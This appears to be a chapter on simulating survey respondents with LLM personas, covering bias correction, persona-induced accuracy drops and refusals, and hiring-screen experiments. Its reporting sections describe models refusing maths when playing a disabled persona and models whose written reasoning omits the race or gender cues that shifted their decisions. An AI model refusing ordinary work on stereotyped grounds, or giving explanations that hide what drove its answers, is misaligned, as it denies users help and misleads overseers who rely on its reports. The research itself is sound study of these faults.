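A campaign that relied on the personas would stop sending the leaflet to old women, even though none of the personas' averages is off by more than 0.1, the four errors add up to zero, and the average effect over both ages is correct.

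A human sample can correct this. For each of the four groups, the researcher recruits some real women, assigns the leaflet by chance, and also runs a persona of each woman. The corrected average for a group is

*H* + λ(*M* − *m*),

where *H* is the average answer of the women in the sample, *m* the average answer of their own personas, *M* the average over a much larger set of personas of the same kind, and λ a weight. Suppose the sampled 24-year-olds without the leaflet average 3.75 and their personas average 3.65. With a weight of 1, the corrected average is 3.75 + (3.6 − 3.65), or 3.70. The personas had revealed that this sample was slightly more worried than usual. If the sampled women are a random selection, the correction gives the right average over many samples for any weight fixed in advance, however biased the model is. Applied to all four groups, it removes the false difference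 between the ages.

The number of participants this saves depends on how well personas predict individuals. With the best weight and unlimited runs, the variance falls by a share *r*², where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and their personas' answers. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini, which would save only 8 percent of the participants. A regression on the same attributes, trained on thousands of respondents, explained 19 percent of the variance and would save more. A poorly chosen weight can increase the variance. With a correlation of 0.28, if the standard deviation of the personas' answers is 0.8 times that of people's, a weight of 1 makes the variance about 19 percent higher than ignoring the model would.

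Estimating subgroup effects still takes many participants. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, about 1,540 women are needed to measure the difference between the leaflet's effects at the two ages to within 0.2. With personas as good as Gemini's and the best weight, that number falls to about 1,420.

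## Personas on questions with a right answer, and what their written reasoning shows

Comparing personas with real people requires human data, which researchers often lack. Questions with a right answer are easier to check because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is answering. If a model solves a chemistry problem on its own but fails when it plays a religious person, something about the role changed the result, and researchers can see this without surveying religious people. It is harder to decide whether the change is a fault, because the prompt may have asked for a persona that knows little chemistry.

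### A stereotype the model denied

The best-known check of this kind is *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023). It tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 with 19 personas, including "a physically-disabled person", "a Religious person" and "a lifelong Republican". Under each persona, the model answered almost 4,000 questions from 24 tests, on subjects such as college physics, law and programming. The scores are averages over three wordings of the persona instruction and three runs of each.

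When the researchers asked directly whether a disabled or an able-bodied person is better at maths, the model replied that disability has nothing to do with it. But when it played a disabled person, it often refused to do the maths and gave the disability as the reason. On average, the disabled persona scored 33 percent lower than the able-bodied one in relative terms (for example, 40 percent correct instead of 60), and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 tests. On college chemistry, the religious persona scored 69 percent lower than a persona described only as "a human". The human persona did as well as the model with no persona, so the instruction to play a role did not lower the scores by itself.

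An auditor who had only asked the model about its views would have found nothing wrong. Gupta and colleagues conclude that training against bias had only a superficial effect. The contrast they found fits that conclusion, but they didn't examine the training itself.

Refusals made up 58 percent of the disabled persona's errors, and a rough calculation suggests that they may explain nearly all of its drop in accuracy. Suppose the human persona got 60 of 100 questions right. The disabled persona scored at least 35 percent lower, so it got 39 right and 61 wrong. About 35 of those 61 errors were refusals, so it answered 65 questions and got 39 of them right, the same 60 percent as the human persona. If the human persona got 70 percent right instead, the disabled persona would be right on 67 percent of the questions it answered. So the model may have reasoned about as well as usual in this role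 when it answered.

For the personas defined by politics, race or gender, refusals made up less than 11 percent of errors, so any drop must come mostly from wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on the questions that both had answered. In their main example, a Trump supporter scored 39 percent lower than an Obama supporter on college mathematics. But that test has only 99 questions, and this analysis used a single run with one wording. If the scores were 33 and 20 correct answers, the gap would barely exceed what chance produces when the errors are independent. It is also one of 120 comparisons. The general finding that wrong answers also increase in some roles is more believable than the 39 percent figure.

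The claim that 80 percent of the personas showed bias also needs care, because it counts every persona with a significant drop on at least one test. If each of 24 independent tests has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a false drop, 46 percent of personas will have at least one by chance. The large drops in total scores can't be this kind of chance result, because they are measured over thousands of questions. But like most studies of its time, this one had no paraphrase baseline to compare the small drops against.

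Gupta and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. Telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the role as being as competent as any human did little, and the last instruction widened the gap between the atheist and the religious persona. These instructions came after one that called it "critical" to stay true to the role's characteristics, so the model had to reconcile the two. Giving the persona a relevant profession worked much better. "A physically disabled historian" lost far less accuracy on history questions. But this method helps only if the researcher knows in advance what expertise each question needs.

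The November 2023 release of ChatGPT-3.5 had larger drops than the June release. GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, had much smaller drops, and only 5 of the 12 personas tested on it differed significantly from the human persona in total score. The gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas shrank most clearly. Those results come from one prompt wording and one run.

### Names, colours and experts

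It is possible to argue about how well a religious person should do in chemistry, but not about how well a person called Gustavo should. *Principled Personas*, which the discussion of placebo attributes mentioned briefly, tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The irrelevant personas consisted of one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. For each task, the measure of robustness is

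Rob = min over *p* of [Acc(*p*) − Acc(no persona)],

where *p* runs over the irrelevant personas of one kind. It should be zero. Depending on the model and the kind of persona, it differed significantly from zero on 14 to 59 percent of the tasks, usually because accuracy fell. The worst drops were close to 30 percentage points. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the 59 percent includes Llama-3.1-70B with favourite colours.

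Taking the minimum exaggerates the problem, because the worst of twelve noisy differences will usually be negative even for a perfectly robust model. But a regression that averaged over the irrelevant personas also showed a significant drop, so the effect isn't just a result of the measure. A program extracted the answers by matching fixed patterns, so some of the largest drops may come from replies in an unexpected format. The smallest Qwen model in Guerra-Solano and Li's study lost many points that way.

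Expert personas, such as "You are an expert in biology", should at least not reduce accuracy. They improved it or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The gains came mainly from personas that another model proposed after reading each question, such as an expert in ancient history or, more narrowly, in Minoan civilization. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37 percent of tasks with experts at the intermediate level of detail, but Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 percent of tasks with the narrowest experts and better on only half as many.

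We can't credit the role for all of this gain, because the tailored persona also tells the model what the question is about. "You are an expert in the properties of the ceiling function" contains a useful hint about how to solve a problem, even without the claim to expertise. Expert personas with one fixed description for the whole task gave no significant gain on average, which is what we would expect if the hint mattered more than the role. Testing a prompt that names the topic without assigning a role would show how much of the gain comes from the hint.

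The same study measured whether personas that ought to know more do better. It ranked them by the expected order and by their scores, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If only two neighbouring levels swap places, τ is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. The measure ignores the size of the differences, so a model whose accuracy crept up from 60.0 to 60.5 percent in the right order would score a perfect 1. The study's regressions do give sizes:

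| Attribute | From lowest to highest | Gain per level (points) | Gain over the whole range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | uneducated to graduate, six levels | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Specialization | broad to niche expert, three levels | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Match with the subject | unrelated to matching expert, three levels | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last column assumes equal steps, which is only roughly true, since the graduate persona did worse than its place in the order implies.

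Three remedies had mixed results. The first told the model to match the persona's knowledge but ignore attributes that don't bear on the task. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. The third combined the two. All three did more harm than good in the smaller models. In the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, they brought the effect of names and colours closer to zero and kept the benefit of expertise. But the personas' results then often followed the expected order less closely, especially after a revision, because the model has difficulty abandoning a correct first answer even when the persona shouldn't know it.

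These models all date from 2024 or earlier. Guerra-Solano and Li published in 2026 but also used older models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and found that the best and worst personas changed with the settings. So there is good evidence that more parameters alone didn't fix the problem, but very little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Those models are easy to test, and their accuracy makes the results easier to interpret. If a model gets 99 percent of a set of questions right with no persona, nearly all the additional errors it makes in a role come from the role or from the added text, and a few placebo personas can separate the two effects.

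### When the persona is supposed to fail

If a prompt says that the persona left school at ten, some users would want the model to get a calculus question wrong. A teacher practising on simulated pupils would want this, and so would a researcher estimating how many people can work out the interest on a loan, because personas that always calculate correctly would make the estimate far too high. *Principled Personas* therefore counts it as a success when less educated personas score lower.

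The role-play defence also partly applies to the older results. One of Gupta and colleagues' three instructions read, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." The other two demanded strict loyalty to the identity or its attributes. A model that follows these instructions has to answer with a religious person's knowledge of chemistry, and with no other information about that person, it may rely on what its training text associates with religion. Someone could also argue that real groups differ in their average test scores, so equal scores for all personas wouldn't be faithful either.

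Gupta and colleagues reply that none of their 19 personas has a justifiable reason to score lower. This is convincing for physical disability. Using a wheelchair doesn't reduce what a person knows about world history, yet the model's score on that test fell 64 percent when it answered as the disabled persona. The model also scored lower as some personas than as "an average human", so it can't only have been replacing its superhuman knowledge with ordinary human knowledge.

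A persona that was both disabled and religious scored higher than one that was only disabled or only religious. This result is also hard to reconcile with the model faithfully acting out what such a person knows. If it had been estimating a person's ability from two supposed disadvantages, the combination should have scored lowest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each attribute triggers the stereotype on different questions and that the other attribute then moderates it. The refusals may instead have depended on short, familiar descriptions, with a longer one making them less likely.

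Personas can reproduce the direction of a real difference between group averages and still get its size wrong. Suppose that real religious people get 40 percent of a chemistry test right and other people 42 percent, while the personas get 20 and 60 percent. The personas' gap is 20 times too large, so the role-play is inaccurate. For education, the gap is surely much too small. Personas with no schooling and with a graduate education differ by only 3.5 points on a set of tasks that includes university-level physics and law. The models mostly fail to play an uneducated person, though their accuracy does drop when a favourite colour is mentioned.

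The kinds of errors a persona makes also matter. People with little schooling miss calculus questions more often than simple addition, and they tend to make particular mistakes, such as adding two fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators. A model that plays the persona well should reproduce both patterns. A model that has only become less accurate will scatter its errors, and one that refuses to answer won't make these human errors.

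The researcher can also change the request, for example by comparing "Answer as this person would, including any mistakes" with "You are this person, but give the correct answer". If the low score disappears with the second version, the model was following instructions in the first. If it remains, the attribute affects answers that it shouldn't. Anyone who uses a persona only for its tone, for instance in a tutoring program, needs the second version to prevent the low score for every persona.

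### Partisans and unwelcome evidence

In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence so as to reach a conclusion they already favour. In politics, this can lead them to get questions wrong because of who they are. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four earlier studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models from five families. The models had no persona, and they didn't show the human pattern, though some changes in the information they received affected how often they declined to give an opinion.

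This is a useful starting point for persona research, because it means that a model playing a partisan won't produce the human bias just by being a language model trained on human text. The bias would have to come from the role. To look for it, a researcher could show a persona a small table of invented crime figures from cities with and without a handgun ban, and ask whether crime fell more in the cities with the ban. In half of the runs the correct answer is yes, and in the other half she swaps the column labels so that it is no. For a persona who opposes gun control, the measure is

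*m* = Acc(table shows the ban failing) − Acc(table shows the ban working).

If the persona correctly reads 90 percent of the tables with welcome results and 70 percent of those with unwelcome results, *m* is 20 percentage points. Running the same tables with no persona shows whether one version is harder, and relabelling them as results for a skin cream shows whether the subject matters. A persona that supports gun control should be more accurate on the tables that the first persona misreads more often.

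A positive *m* would be a reasoning failure in an assistant, but it might make a simulated voter more realistic, though only if real opponents of gun control show a difference of about the same size. A persona that misreads every table that contradicts its views exaggerates partisan bias.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The refusals in Gupta and colleagues' study were easy to find because they mentioned the attribute and the conclusion drawn from it. But evidence from hiring decisions shows that we can't conclude an attribute had no influence just because a persona's written reasoning never mentions it.

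Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real IT résumés. They changed the candidate's name to suggest a Black or white man or woman and kept the qualifications the same. Every prompt also included one of four warnings against discrimination. With simple prompts, the differences between groups were close to zero. When the prompts included a company's name, location and culture description, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

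Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the explanations that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave for their decisions, using both a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the name on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never referred to the candidate's race or gender on any of them.

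Some of those 63 decisions would probably have changed with any new name, so a changed decision doesn't by itself prove hidden influence. But the changes mostly favoured the same groups, so the name affected the résumé decisions overall, and the explanations left this out.

A second experiment approached the question from inside the model. For four open models, Karvonen and Marks averaged the internal activations for texts about one group and for texts about another, and took the difference as a direction *u* that represents race or gender. At every layer they replaced an activation *v* with

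*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* points along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit sets every candidate to this midpoint. The gaps in interview rates then shrank, typically to less than one point and never to more than 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumé gave only a college that suggested the candidate's race. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the model's representation of the attribute changed the decisions. It comes from different models than the analysis of the explanations, however, so no single model went through both tests.

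The model judges these candidates rather than playing them. A model told not to discriminate has a reason to leave race out of its explanation, whereas one given a persona is encouraged to mention the persona's attributes. It may therefore be more open about what influenced its answers when it plays a persona. But it may also cite the wrong attributes, for instance by mentioning the persona's age in every explanation when the answer depended on income.

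A researcher can test this on the invented women of 24 and 71. She runs both personas with written reasoning and counts how often the reasoning mentions age when the answers differ. With some open models, she can then swap the reasoning, for example by putting the younger woman's reasoning into the older woman's prompt and having the model produce only the final answer. Suppose the younger persona is "very worried" in 58 percent of runs and the older one in 34 percent, but the older one reaches 55 percent when it continues from the younger one's reasoning. Then 21 of the 24 points of difference come from the reasoning, and the other 3 do not. The reasoning can have this effect even if it never mentions age, because the age may have determined which considerations the model wrote down.

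### Whether more reasoning helps

In the hiring study, one company's description biased three leading models. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt told them to be highly selective. Testing only the first setting would have made written reasoning look like a reliable fix.

Opinion questions have no right answer, and the benefits of reasoning about them are less obvious. Having open models reason before they answer political survey questions hasn't consistently brought their answers closer to people's. In Tosato and colleagues' tests, reasoning also tended to make personality ratings more variable. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American survey on policy issues. They found that results were weak for subgroups and severely sensitive to the wording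 of the prompt, and they doubt that the models reach their answers by sound reasoning about the respondent.

More reasoning could even make a model's simulation of people less accurate. A model reasoning about a described person usually works out what such a person would most probably say, and real people often say something else. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew report, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. A model that reasoned from "Republican" to the typical Republican answer in every run would make both errors worse. A model that used the same effort to consider how much Republicans disagree might reduce them, so it is worth comparing prompts that ask for each kind of reasoning, as well as different amounts of reasoning.

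Such a comparison should keep the model, personas and questions the same and change only the reasoning setting. It needs several runs per persona and should report the spread of answers and the gaps between groups along with the average error. It should also include some arithmetic or factual questions, which take little effort to add and help with interpretation. If more reasoning raises the scores on those questions but leaves the opinions as far from people's as before, it has improved the model's problem solving but not its portrayal of the people it plays.
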